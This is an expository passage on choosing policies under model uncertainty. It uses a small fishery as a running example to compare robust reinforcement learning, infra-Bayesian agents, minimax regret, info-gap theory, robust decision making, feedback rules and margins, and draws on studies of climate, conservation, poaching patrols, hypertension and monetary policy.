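Experiments on robust training mostly use games and simulated robots, where researchers can change the environment after training and repeat the test many times. The results apply to a fishery only to the extent that the errors in its model are of the same kind as those tested.

Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, tested wrong odds. Their method modifies Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating many possible futures from the present state. At each step it uses the worst transition probabilities within a set radius. In one test, an agent has to cross a frozen lake without falling through a hole, and its moves sometimes slip. The team planned with one chance of slipping and then ran the agent with another, over 100 random seeds. Here are the percentages of successful crossings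 when the planner assumed a 30% chance of slipping:

| Actual chance of slipping | Standard planner | Robust, total variation | Robust, chi-squared | Robust, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 18 | 55 | 58 |
| 30% | 10 | 12 | 35 | 32 |
| 50% | 7 | 8 | 18 | 20 |

The chi-squared and Wasserstein versions succeeded far more often than the standard planner in every row, including the middle row, where the planner's odds were right. A standard planner with the right odds and enough search should be hard to beat, so much of the advantage probably came from better search within the time allowed. When the ice was more slippery than planned, the standard planner lost 30% of its successes, the Wasserstein version 38% and the chi-squared version 49%, so the robust planners did better without being less sensitive to the error. The team's option-trading test gives stronger support for robust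 planning. When the planners assumed a 50% chance that the price would rise at each step but the true chance was 80%, the standard planner's reward fell from about 5 to almost nothing, while the robust versions earned modest but steady returns. In all these tests, the planner's model included every possible outcome, and only the probabilities were wrong.

Herremans and colleagues came closer to testing agents against an error that nobody had listed. They trained agents in the normal way to control a simulated robot arm and a one-legged hopping robot. Then, without retraining, each agent planned a few steps ahead with its learned model while an adversary shifted every predicted state a short distance in the most harmful direction. The tests used robots with a different body mass, friction, damping or gearing, with five separately trained agents and 20 runs for each. The added planning reduced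 the loss of performance in every case, including those with two changes at once.

The adversary altered predicted positions and speeds without representing mass or friction, and this protected the robots against physical changes that had not been specified to it. A Wasserstein-style set for a fishery would aim for the same effect by altering next year's stock without specifying the predator. However, the physical changes were simple. They lasted for the whole run and added no new states, so they are a better guide to an unexpected growth rate than to a mating threshold.

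Performance also depended on the method's settings. For the hopping robot, it was stable at radii from 0.045 to 0.075 and declined at 0.12. For the arm, planning without an adversary produced much of the benefit. The team also had to cut planning short wherever several learned models disagreed. Without that precaution, the arm did worse than with no planning, because the planner exploited errors in the model.

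Infra-Bayesianism, a 2020 theory from AI safety research, addresses the more basic problem that an agent's hypotheses may not include the real world. An infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them. Otherwise, it keeps a set of unweighted hypotheses and chooses the policy with the best worst case. When an observation rules out a possible future, the agent records the value its plan would have had there, so that it does not abandon a good plan halfway through.

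Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a first working version of an infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on a gambling problem. The agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, one of which pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%. The world may be safe or risky, and in a risky world the better lever also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent left the probability of a risky world unspecified, while each Bayesian agent started with a specific estimate. Of the Bayesian agents, the results below include only those that always chose the lever with the highest expected reward. Regret is how much worse an agent did than the best policy for its world.

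| Worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent matched a Bayesian agent with the right odds and did far better than one with badly wrong odds. In the mostly safe worlds, however, its caution led to a median regret of 39.6, more than half the available reward. An agent would lose that much by pulling the worse lever almost every time for 100 turns.

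The Bayesian agent failed because the odds it assumed were extremely wrong. The reported figures fit runs of 100 turns in which each pull of the trapped lever had a 1% chance of catastrophe. Each pull then carries an average loss of about 10 points against a gain of 0.4, so a Bayesian who thought the risky world more than about 4% likely would have avoided the lever too. An ordinary manager who kept a modest reserve for this kind of danger would have got most of the same protection.

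This experiment tested what Hansen and Sargent call ambiguity. The agent's hypotheses covered both kinds of world from the start, including the trap and its penalty, but the agent did not know how likely the risky world was. Aryal and colleagues describe their agent as a proof of concept, limited to small sets of hypotheses and to problems in which actions do not change the state of the world. That excludes fisheries, where this year's catch determines what is left to catch next year.

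## Comparing policies across many possible worlds

Training often produces several policies that recommend different catches. To compare them, an analyst can run each policy in each plausible model and tabulate the results. The manager then needs a criterion for choosing a policy.

Suppose the candidates for the small fishery are constant harvest rates of 10%, 15% and 20%. The manager thinks r is 0.2 with a probability of 5%, 0.3 with a probability of 15% and 0.4 with a probability of 80%. The long-run results, in tonnes a year, are:

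| Harvest rate | Yield if r = 0.2 | Yield if r = 0.3 | Yield if r = 0.4 | Expected yield | Lowest yield | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 66.7 | 75 | 72.5 | 50 | 25 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 75 | 93.75 | 88.1 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 20% | 0 | 66.7 | 100 | 90 | 0 | 50 |

A manager who maximises expected yield multiplies each yield by its probability, adds up the results and chooses the 20% rate. This method uses everything the manager believes, but the choice can depend on probabilities that nobody knows well. If the chance that r is 0.2 were 10% instead of 5%, and the chance that r is 0.4 were 5 percentage points lower, the 15% rate would have the higher expected yield.

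Maximin, the worst-case criterion that robust training uses, needs no probabilities. Here it selects the 10% rate, which has the highest figure in the "Lowest yield" column. But with that rate, the manager gives up 25 tonnes a year in the world that is 80% likely. Maximin would still select 10% if its advantage in the worst world were only one kilogram.

Minimax regret goes back to a 1951 paper by Leonard Savage. A policy's regret is how far its catch falls short of the best policy's catch in the same world. When r is 0.4, for example, the 10% rate has a regret of 25 tonnes. The manager chooses the rate whose largest regret across the possible worlds is smallest, which is 15%. Like maximin, this criterion needs no probabilities, but it also counts the catch forgone in good worlds.

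### A growth rate that nobody listed

Now suppose r is really 0.12, which is not in the table. The 10% rate, which the manager using maximin chose, yields about 17 tonnes a year from a stock of 167 tonnes, while the other two rates wipe out the stock.

This was luck, because maximin led to the 10% rate only because somebody had listed an r of 0.2. If the list had contained only 0.3 and 0.4, it would have led to 15%, and the stock would have died out. Even at the 10% rate, an r of 0.09 would destroy the stock, and so would the mating threshold at 200 tonnes, since the surviving stock is smaller than that. Caution about listed dangers tends to help against unlisted ones that work in the same way, such as another cause of slow growth, but it may not help against ones that work differently, such as adult cod eating the young.

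Once somebody thinks of r = 0.12, the manager can add it to the table, but minimax regret still selects the 15% rate, even though that rate destroys the stock in one of the listed worlds. In the new world, the 15% rate lands only 17 tonnes less than the best of the three candidates, which is smaller than the 10% rate's regret of 25 tonnes when r is 0.4. The regret is small because the calculation counts only tonnes landed, and an unproductive stock yields few tonnes at any harvest rate. A manager who cares whether the fish survive has to include survival in the score.

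The choice between two candidates can also depend on a third that nobody would adopt. If the manager adds a harvest rate of 6%, which lands 30 tonnes when r is 0.12, the largest regret of the 15% rate rises to 30 tonnes, so the manager now chooses 10%. The 6% rate is itself a poor candidate, with a regret of 49 tonnes when r is 0.4. Measuring regret against the best possible policy for each world, instead of the best candidate, prevents this, but finding that policy for every world takes a lot of computing when the models are large.

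### How fast to cut carbon emissions

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, applied minimax regret to climate policy. They used integrated assessment models, which link the economy to the climate and weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. They built 100 of these from published parts:

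| Part of the model | Versions |
|---|---|
| Population, economic growth and emissions without new policies | 5 |
| Response of the climate to emissions | 2 |
| Cost of cutting emissions, with net removal of carbon dioxide possible after 2050 or only after 2100 | 2 |
| Economic damage from warming | 5 |

For each model, the team found the path of emissions cuts up to 2300 that maximized expected welfare, averaged over that model's uncertain parameters. They then ran each of the 100 paths in all 100 models and calculated the regret for each of the 10,000 pairs.

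The robust path, which has the smallest maximum regret, eliminates net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050 and then removes more than the economy emits. About 80% of the candidate paths reach net zero later than that, and 30% only after 2100. The path that maximises average welfare when all 100 models get equal weight reaches net zero nearly thirty years later than the robust path. Under the robust path, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the models and never exceeds 2.6°C, whereas across all 10,000 pairs of path and model it averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C. These figures are averages over each model's uncertain parameters, so warming in a single run could be higher.

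The robust path cuts emissions quickly because, in these models, cutting too little is a worse mistake than cutting too much. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the optimum causes roughly four times as much regret on average as emitting 500 billion tonnes less, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as high. Much of this asymmetry comes from the possibility that warming permanently slows economic growth. A one-off loss of 2% of output makes the economy 2% smaller for that year only, whereas lowering annual growth from 2% to 1% for 50 years leaves it 39% smaller than it would otherwise have been. Assumptions about population, growth and emissions also matter a great deal. Paths designed for a future with low emissions cut slowly and do badly if that future does not occur.

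Aversion to regret may not explain the thirty-year difference. Rennels and colleagues also ranked the 100 paths by average regret, and the path with the lowest average was nearly the same as the robust path until 2050. A path's average regret is the average of the best attainable welfare, which is the same for every path, minus the path's own average welfare. The path with the lowest average regret therefore also has the highest average welfare. A planner who gave the models equal weight, choosing among the 100 candidates, would also have reached zero by 2050. The slower path came from an optimisation that was not restricted to those candidates, so some of the difference may come from the choice of candidates, or from the limits the team set on how fast emissions can fall.

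The minimax result also depends heavily on one of the five damage estimates, in which warming affects economic growth. When extended beyond this century, the original version of this estimate gives Mongolia, Iceland and Finland benefits thousands of times the size of their economies, so the team capped the gains at 500% of output. Because minimax regret uses no probabilities, even a very unlikely estimate can determine the answer if it is included. The modeller still has to decide whether to include it, and leaving it out treats it as impossible.

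Rennels and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave out many possible climate tipping points, although the sea-level component allows for rapid disintegration of the Antarctic ice sheet. Both versions of the cost of cutting emissions come from the same earlier model, and neither represents the social and political obstacles in detail. Every path is fixed at the start, so nobody in the simulation learns or changes course. The team tested a higher discount rate, which generally slowed the cuts but did not change the main findings.

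Omissions like these can have large effects. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) describes a model with five interacting tipping risks: a change in the Atlantic's circulation, the loss of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, dieback of the Amazon rainforest and a more persistent El Niño. Including them raised the initial social cost of carbon (the value of the damage done by one more tonne of emissions) nearly eightfold. Adding more tipping points to the 100 models would probably increase the regret from cutting emissions too slowly, while adding missing obstacles to rapid decarbonisation would increase the regret from trying to cut quickly. The asymmetry among the models does not show which omission matters more.

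Minimising regret also leads to more protection on coasts than ordinary cost minimisation does, according to *Regret-based global coastal adaptation decision-making under sea level uncertainty* (Wong, 2026). Most of the stretches of coast whose plan changed got more protection, mainly through retreat from land up to a higher elevation. Flood damage fell by 3% to 50%, while the total cost of adaptation stayed about the same. The study assumed that planners could put every measure in place immediately. In general, though, a regret criterion favours erring in whichever direction mistakes lead to smaller losses. In the small fishery, it led to a higher harvest rate than maximin did.

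### Looking for the conditions under which a policy fails

A single score for each policy does not show in which worlds it performs badly. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed, keeps the full table of results and searches it for patterns. It is meant for deep uncertainty, in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities.

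*A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* describes a method in which analysts propose a strategy, identify the groups of futures in which it does badly, and work out what they would have to give up to guard against those futures. They then revise the strategy and repeat the process.

*Robust Conservation Planning for Biodiversity Under Climate Change Uncertainty* (Rutschmann, Moskwik and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to plan protected areas for 22 species. Such planning is difficult because forecasts of where a species will be able to live often disagree about both the direction and the size of the change. Estimates of the share of species threatened with extinction by 2100 range from 1% to 80% (Parmesan, Rutschmann and colleagues, 2025, *Conservation planning for climate change amid deep uncertainties*).

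Rutschmann and colleagues first generated many possible futures for each species. For Carole's fritillary, a butterfly, they combined four statistical methods for mapping habitat, four choices of region and 11 pairs of global and regional climate models to produce 176 maps of future habitat. Each map scores the suitability of every location from 0 to 1. They did not average the maps into one forecast for the test because they did not know which future was most likely.

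They then drew up five general conservation strategies using combined maps of present or future habitat at several geographical scales, taking into account land that government agencies already owned. One kind of map marked a location as suitable if at least half the models predicted it would be, and a stricter kind required at least 95%. Using the stricter map means buying land that nearly every model predicts to be suitable, but there may be very little of it.

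Next, they tested every strategy in every future and judged each strategy by its reliability, meaning how consistently it performed well, and by its potential for regret. They wanted to find each strategy's strengths and weaknesses so that a planner could choose one strategy or combine several into a better one.

Some of the same researchers worked on an earlier pilot. *Demonstrating the Applicability of a Robust Decision Making (RDM) to Conservation Decision-Making*, by Tingstad, Lempert and colleagues, compares two ways of buying land for the northern pygmy salamander, which lives high in the southern Appalachians. Under the static strategy, the planner immediately buys the plot with the best average forecast. Under the adaptive strategy, the planner leases the best two plots and buys one later, once it is clearer which climate projection is coming true. The drawback of leasing is that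 habitat on a leased plot may deteriorate without proper management.

Across 1,430 futures, the adaptive strategy usually did slightly better. The choice of environmental variables in the habitat model accounted for 51% of the variance among the forecasts, the type of model for 37%, and the climate projection for only 6%. Planners using the adaptive strategy were therefore waiting for information about one of the smaller sources of uncertainty. They might instead spend money on finding out what the salamander needs before paying for leases.

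The same search in the small fishery would show when each harvest rate fails to yield at least 50 tonnes a year. The 20% rate fails if r is below about 0.27, the 15% rate if it is below 0.225, and the 10% rate if it is below 0.20. These thresholds apply whatever the cause of the slow growth, so the manager can ask fishers and biologists what might slow growth that much, and they may mention a predator or disease that no model contains.

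This is an advantage over a list of probabilities, but the search can only find patterns in the futures that somebody has simulated. The butterfly maps predict habitat from climate, but fritillary caterpillars eat violets. If violets didn't spread into newly suitable areas, all 176 maps could be wrong in the same way. In the salamander pilot, the team left out deforestation and invasive species.

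### How wrong the best guess can be

In info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, a manager first decides what result would be good enough, then asks how wrong the best guess could be before a policy failed to achieve it. Researchers have used the theory to compare conservation plans by how much error they tolerate before a species reaches an extinction threshold.

Let r̃ be the best guess, and let U(α) contain every growth rate within α of it. As α increases, the set widens. The robustness of a policy π is the largest α for which the policy still meets the requirement everywhere in the set:

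robustness(π) = max { α : yield(π, r) ≥ requirement for every r in U(α) }

With a best guess of 0.4, the three harvest rates can withstand the following errors in r:

| Required yield (tonnes a year) | 10% rate | 15% rate | 20% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.133 |
| 70 | 0.067 | 0.119 | 0.092 |
| 90 | Fails even at r = 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.036 |

The most robust rate is 10% for a requirement of 50 tonnes, 15% for 70 tonnes and 20% for 90 tonnes. The theory shows that a manager who insists on 90 tonnes can tolerate only a very small error in the growth rate. This may be a reason to require less, but the theory does not determine which requirement is right.

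The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has objected that info-gap theory searches only around the best guess. If uncertainty is severe, the best guess may be badly wrong, and then the manager learns little from how a policy performs near it. For example, if the best guess for the growth rate r is 0.4, policy A might meet the requirement only when r is between 0.3 and 0.5, while policy B fails only when r is between 0.34 and 0.36. A's robustness is 0.10 and B's is 0.04, so a manager using info-gap would choose A, although B works for a much wider range of growth rates. Sniedovich has also argued that the method is a form of maximin applied near the best guess, and so offers no special protection against severe uncertainty.

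Defenders of info-gap reply that the method does not assume the truth is close to the best guess. The set can expand without limit, and the analysis measures how far it can expand before a policy fails. Unlike ordinary maximin analysis, it does not require specifying how bad the worst case could be. Defenders add that a manager has to start from some estimate and benefits from knowing how much error each policy tolerates.

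This reply works well in the small fishery, because a harvest rate that meets the requirement at one value of r also meets it at every higher value. Changing the best guess from 0.4 to 0.35 would reduce all the robustness figures by the same amount, so their order would not change, provided every rate still met the requirement at 0.35. The reply is weaker for policies like A and B, because the search stops at B's first failure and never reaches the growth rates at which B is better. It is also weaker when several quantities are uncertain, because the modeller has to decide how large an error in one is equivalent to a given error in another.

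Increasing α only widens the range of r, so neither side's argument covers a mechanism missing from the model, such as the mating threshold.

### Learning a policy with small regret

Minimax regret is easy to apply to three harvest rates, but the policy with the lowest maximum regret may not be among them. Searching for it is difficult because regret depends on the best policy for each world, and finding that policy can take a whole training run. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2021) introduces MIRROR, an algorithm that uses reinforcement learning to search for minimax-regret plans for patrols against poachers.

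MIRROR treats the problem as a game. One player, the agent, looks for a policy with low regret. The other player, "nature", looks for the conditions under which the agent's regret is highest. The algorithm starts with a few policies and one set of conditions, then repeats these steps:

1. It finds the best mix of policies for the agent and the most damaging mix of conditions for nature, using only those found so far.
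2. It trains a new policy to do as well as possible against nature's mix.
3. It searches for new conditions that give the agent's mix the highest regret, and trains the best policy for those conditions at the same time.
4. It adds the new policies and conditions to the game, along with slightly altered versions, and stops when neither player can gain more than a small amount.

The small fishery shows how this leads to a compromise. Suppose r can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4 and the agent starts with a harvest rate of 20%. Its regret is largest, at 50 tonnes, when r is 0.2. The best harvest rate for that r is 10%, whose regret is largest when r is 0.4. With only these two harvest rates and two growth rates, the most damaging mix of growth rates gives a weight of one-third to 0.2 and two-thirds to 0.4. The best reply to that mix is a harvest rate of 15%. Further rounds bring the rate close to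 14%, where the largest regret is 8.6 tonnes, compared with 12.5 for the best rate in the original table.

In the poaching problem, a policy divides limited patrol effort among areas of a park each month to maximise the amount of wildlife at the end of the planning period. Xu and colleagues based their model of poachers on seven years of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, including 138,000 GPS points from patrols. Areas had less poaching in the period after they were patrolled more, but more poaching after patrols in neighbouring areas, which suggests that some poachers simply moved. In the model, the chance of a snare in an area depends on how attractive the area is to poachers and on recent patrols there and nearby.

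Xu and colleagues proved that MIRROR gets within a chosen margin of the lowest possible maximum regret in a finite number of rounds. This result applies to a model with a fixed form and uncertain parameters with specified ranges, such as the attractiveness of each area. Xu (2023), in *Learning and Planning under Uncertainty for Conservation Decisions*, notes that poachers may also respond to local informants. The model assumes that poachers react to past patrols, so no choice of parameters would represent informants who warned them about the next day's patrol.

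Xu prefers minimax regret to maximin, which tends to produce overly cautious policies, but describes a weakness of minimax regret. The wider the uncertainty about one group, the more a minimax-regret policy tends to favour that group. In a park, the policy might send patrols to a poorly surveyed area because the model allows an enormous loss there, even if the best evidence suggests that another area needs them more. The policy responds only to the width of the ranges the modeller entered, so it sends no patrols in response to a danger that nobody thought of.

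### Limiting the loss in every model

Sometimes several actions would do nearly as well as the best one in every plausible model. Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, developed a method that gives the decision-maker a menu of such actions, partly because people know things the model omits and a single recommendation doesn't let them use that knowledge.

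In each state s, the policy recommends a set of actions, Π(s). The decision-maker may choose any of them, and may choose differently each time. For each model M, the method compares the best possible value with the value achieved if the decision-maker always makes the least favourable choices from the menus. The largest gap over all the models must stay below a limit Δ(s):

max over M of [ V*(s, M) − min over choices from Π of V(s, M) ] ≤ Δ(s)

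Subject to that limit, the method includes as many actions as possible. It has to evaluate whole sequences of choices because small losses add up. A choice that loses 1 tonne looks harmless, but repeating it every year for 30 years loses 30 tonnes.

Both values in the comparison must come from the same model. In the small fishery, the 20% rate yields nothing when r is 0.2, while the best policy yields 100 tonnes when r is 0.4. Subtracting the first from the second gives a loss of 100 tonnes, which cannot occur in any single world. The actual maximum regret is 50 tonnes. Song and Marrero prove that finding a model that breaks the limit is NP-hard when the uncertainty in each state and action is independent, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. They therefore also use bounds that are quicker to calculate. If a bound stays below the limit, the menu is safe in all the models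 considered, but the method may also reject some safe menus.

Song and Marrero tested the method on treatments for high blood pressure, with uncertain forecasts of each patient's blood pressure and cholesterol. About 32 million American adults in the study had more than one treatment available. With a loss limit of 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, or about 11 days in full health, the method could offer alternatives to 93.6% of them. When they built the menus as if the forecasts were certain, the menus met the limit for only 0.2%.

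Hypertension has far better data than most fisheries, so the share of cases with a safe choice could be much smaller for fisheries, but a menu could still be useful. If the limit is 25 tonnes a year, the original table allows the 10% and 15% rates but excludes 20%. The guarantee does not cover an unlisted r of 0.12, at which only the 10% rate keeps the stock alive. But a manager who hears from fishers that the fish are unusually thin could choose 10% that year without overriding the policy.

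## Leaving a margin for what no model contains

A menu of policies lets a manager act on a warning, but some surprises come without warning. Several measures still help then, because they work even if nobody knows what has gone wrong. The simplest is to set each year's catch based on the latest fish count.

### Letting the catch follow the stock

When the unseen predator cut the stock's growth rate, r, from 0.4 to 0.3, the fixed quota wiped out the small fishery's stock. Under a 20% harvest rate, the catch would have fallen as the stock shrank, so the stock would have settled at 333 tonnes and still yielded 89% of the attainable catch.

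Engineers call this feedback. The fleet takes 90 tonnes when the stock drops to 450, 80 when it drops to 400, and so on until the catch is no larger than the growth. The calculation doesn't use the cause of the shortfall, so the correction is the same for a predator, a disease or a lack of food.

Feedback fails if r drops below 0.2, because the fleet then removes fish faster than even a small stock can replace them. It can also fail if the count is wrong. If the fish begin to gather where the survey vessels trawl and the survey reads 50% too high, a 20% harvest rate removes 30% of the real stock. With r at 0.4, the fishery still yields 75 tonnes a year. With r at 0.3, the stock declines toward zero, though it would survive if the count were accurate.

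Constant escapement of 500 tonnes withstands this pair of errors because it closes the fishery whenever the count is low. The stock eventually settles at about 312 tonnes and yields 64 tonnes a year. But in the first year the survey shows about 860 tonnes, the fleet takes 360, and only about 210 remain. If the fish need 200 tonnes to find mates, the rule has avoided a collapse by only about 10 tonnes.

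### Simple rules and finely tuned ones

Economists have tested how well feedback rules carry over from one model to another more thoroughly than ecologists have. A central bank raises its interest rate to slow the economy and lowers it to speed the economy up. Leaving out constants, a typical simple rule is

interest rate = ρ × last quarter's rate + (1 − ρ + α) × inflation + β × output gap

where the output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds the level the economy can sustain, called potential output. A high ρ makes the rate change gradually. More complicated rules respond to a dozen or more quantities.

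Levin, Wieland and Williams (1998), in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, tuned rules to one model of the US economy and then ran them in others. Simple rules with ρ at 1, tuned to the Federal Reserve staff's model, came close to the best three-parameter rules in three other models. Rules with 12 parameters gained little even in the model they were tuned to. They did much worse than simple rules in one other model, but stayed fairly close to them in the Fed's. Levin and colleagues write in their abstract that complicated rules "typically perform poorly" in other models, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

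All four models assumed that people correctly anticipate what the central bank will do. Levin and Williams (2003), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, included a model in which behaviour depends only on the past. They scored rules by a loss that combines swings in inflation, output and interest rates. For scale, this loss was about 125% higher in the 1970s than in the 1990s.

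The best rules for a purely forward-looking model had losses 60% to 120% above the minimum in a mixed model, and more than 3,000% above it when the losses didn't count output. In the backward-looking model, they always made the economy unstable. Simple three-parameter rules tuned to the forward-looking model failed there too. Their ρ was above 1, so a small rise in the interest rate leads to further rises unless inflation falls. People who foresee those rises cut their spending at once, but if nobody looks ahead, the rate overshoots and the swings grow.

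Simplicity alone was therefore not enough, and Levin and Williams had more success when they tuned one simple rule to all three models together. When output had half the weight of inflation, this rule's loss was at most 21% above the minimum in each model. Adding three parameters hardly improved the rule, because the details they could be tuned to differed between models. When inflation was the main goal and output had no weight, no simple rule did well in all three.

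*Real-time Model Uncertainty in the United States* (Tetlow, 2010) studies 46 versions of the Fed staff's main model, which the staff revised repeatedly between 1996 and 2007 because events had surprised them. The earliest version assumed that potential output followed fixed trends, which made unexpectedly fast growth a sign of overheating. When growth kept exceeding the forecasts without the inflation this implied, the staff added equations that let potential output respond.

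Tetlow then tuned rules to the versions of December 1998 and October 2007 and tried each in both. The table gives losses as multiples of the loss from the best Taylor rule, a simple rule that responds to inflation and the output gap:

| What the rule responds to | 1998 model, rule tuned to it | 1998 model, rule tuned to 2007 | 2007 model, rule tuned to it | 2007 model, rule tuned to 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
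| Inflation and output gap (Taylor rule) | 1.00 | 1.66 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Inflation and last interest rate | 1.44 | 23.0 | 4.51 | 7.57 |
| Price level and output gap | 1.04 | 1.53 | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Inflation and change in unemployment | 1.19 | 1.38 | 0.88 | 1.07 |
| Wage growth and output gap | 0.92 | 1.67 | 1.03 | 3.22 |

The unemployment rule held up best. It doesn't require an estimate of potential output, which the staff had to keep revising. Still, Tetlow found that responding to the output gap usually helped, despite the errors in measuring it. The wage rule's result is a reason to be cautious about the word "robust", because Levin, Onatski and colleagues (2005), in *Monetary Policy Under Uncertainty in Micro-Founded Macroeconometric Models*, had called a rule based on wage inflation "remarkably robust" to uncertain parameters. Tetlow suspects that the 1998 results looked so good because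 badly tuned rules do little harm in models where people anticipate policy correctly.

Taylor and Williams (2010), in *Simple and Robust Rules for Monetary Policy*, conclude from two decades of such work that simple rules are frequently more robust than fully optimal ones. "Frequently" seems right, because a simple rule can still be wrong for the job, as constant escapement was when the fleet fished two species that shared a predator. A learned policy with thousands of adjustable weights is finely tuned, so the strongest lesson for its designers is to train it on models that disagree about how the system works.

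### Fishing less than the model allows

An aircraft that carries only enough fuel to reach its destination is slightly cheaper to fly on a normal day, but spare fuel helps with a storm, a closed runway or a problem nobody has thought of. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* to argue that some policies are less fragile than others, even when nobody can estimate the probability of what might happen.

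In the small fishery, the equivalent is a lower harvest rate. If h* is the best rate under the model, a rate of h yields this share of the maximum catch:

1 − (1 − h/h*)²

Because of the square, small margins cost very little:

| Harvest rate | Catch given up if r is 0.4 | Long-run stock if r is 0.4 (tonnes) | The stock dies out if r falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 500 | 0.20 |
| 18% | 1% | 550 | 0.18 |
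| 15% | 6% | 625 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 25% | 750 | 0.10 |

A margin works better when combined with feedback than when applied to a fixed quota. Cutting a fixed quota from 100 tonnes to 90 reduces the catch by 10%, and the stock still collapses if its growth rate r falls below 0.36.

The larger stock is itself a buffer against surprises. If an unknown disease kills half the fish, a stock of 500 tonnes drops to 250, close to the mating threshold, while a stock of 750 drops to 375. No formula gives the right size for the buffer, because a model's error bars don't account for what the model omits. The errors in earlier assessments of similar stocks are a better guide, since they include the effects of past surprises.

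### Closing part of the sea

A manager can also put some of the fish out of the fleet's reach. Tim Lauck and colleagues argued in 1998 that some uncertainty about marine ecosystems will never go away and that managers cannot fully control catches, so they proposed large marine reserves as a hedge. Northern cod once had a similar refuge because older boats could not reach some of the grounds where the cod lived.

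Suppose a reserve covers 40% of the small fishery and the fish never cross its boundary. Even if a bad quota wipes out every fish outside, 400 tonnes survive inside. This protection depends only on keeping boats out, so it holds even if the survey, the estimated growth rate or the reported catch is wrong. But at a 20% harvest rate, the fleet lands 60 tonnes a year from the remaining 60% of the ground, instead of 100 tonnes from all of it. The loss would be smaller if young fish drifted out of the reserve.

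A reserve no longer protects the stock if the fish move too much. If they mix freely over the whole area each year, a fleet that catches every fish outside the reserve takes 60% of the stock annually, and the stock dies out. A reserve of ordinary size would do little for bluefin tuna, which cross the Atlantic. A reserve also can't keep out warm water or disease.

Many real reserves provide less protection than they appear to on a map. In 2014 Graham Edgar and colleagues compared 87 marine protected areas by five features: a ban on fishing, good enforcement, old age, large size and isolation. They found that 59% had only one or two of these features and were ecologically indistinguishable from fished sites.

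### Trial steps and different policies in different places

Some actions are hard to undo. Suppose the manager could introduce a foreign fish that eats the eggs of the cod's predator. The new fish should add 10 tonnes a year to the catch, but there is a 10% chance that something goes wrong and permanently reduces the catch by 60 tonnes a year. Over 30 years, the expected gain is 0.9 × 300 − 0.1 × 1,800, or 90 tonnes.

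The manager could first release sterile fish in one small bay for five years. If the trial reveals any harm, the manager stops. If not, the full release still has 25 years to produce gains. This raises the expected gain to 0.9 × 250, or 225 tonnes, and nobody has to know in advance what the harm would be. The trial would miss a harm that takes ten years to appear, or one that comes from the new fish breeding, because the trial fish are sterile.

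Managers can also use several policies at once. Here are the total yields if the small fishery consists of separate bays, each with its own fish:

| True r | Every bay at 15% | Half the bays at 10%, half at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 94 tonnes | 88 tonnes |
| 0.3 | 75 | 67 |
| 0.2 | 38 | 25 |
| 0.12 | 0, and no fish survive | 8, and fish survive in half the bays |

The mixture yields less unless r falls below 0.175, but it keeps some fish alive when r is between 0.10 and 0.15, where the uniform policy leaves none. A uniform rate of 10% would have saved the fish in every bay, so mixing isn't the best protection when everyone agrees which direction is cautious. It is more useful when nobody knows which direction that is. The manager can also learn from it what other policies would do. In Boettiger's overfished example, letting one bay fill to 80% of its capacity would have revealed that the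 fish grow much faster there.

### What evolution does differently

Mixing policies is a small version of what Lehman and colleagues think machine learning lacks. In the usual approach, which they call "anticipate-and-train", designers collect the situations they can think of, train one policy on all of them and release it. This assumes a closed world, in which nothing of a new kind happens.

They trace the assumption to the mathematics of reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process has fixed rules, and a system is usually trained under the same rules it will face in use. Discounting gives distant disasters little weight. With γ at 0.95, a loss in year 50 counts for less than 8% of the same loss today. Training also runs in separate episodes, so a simulated fishery resets after each collapse.

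Robust training relaxes some of these assumptions, but somebody still has to specify what may vary. Lehman and colleagues argue that training a policy hard against a list of dangers can even make it more fragile, because it comes to depend on the list being complete. If hundreds of managers adopt the same policy, they will also all fail at the same time.

Evolution can produce organisms that thrive in unfamiliar environments without any forecast of what they will face there. Zebra mussels, for example, reached North America's Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s. They spread rapidly and outcompeted native species, even though their ancestors had not evolved in those lakes. Lehman and colleagues explain such successes by "diversify-and-filter". Life keeps producing varied organisms, each an implicit bet on how to survive. These organisms create new problems for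 one another, and the lineages that can't cope die out. Evolution can change any part of an organism's design, including how an animal learns.

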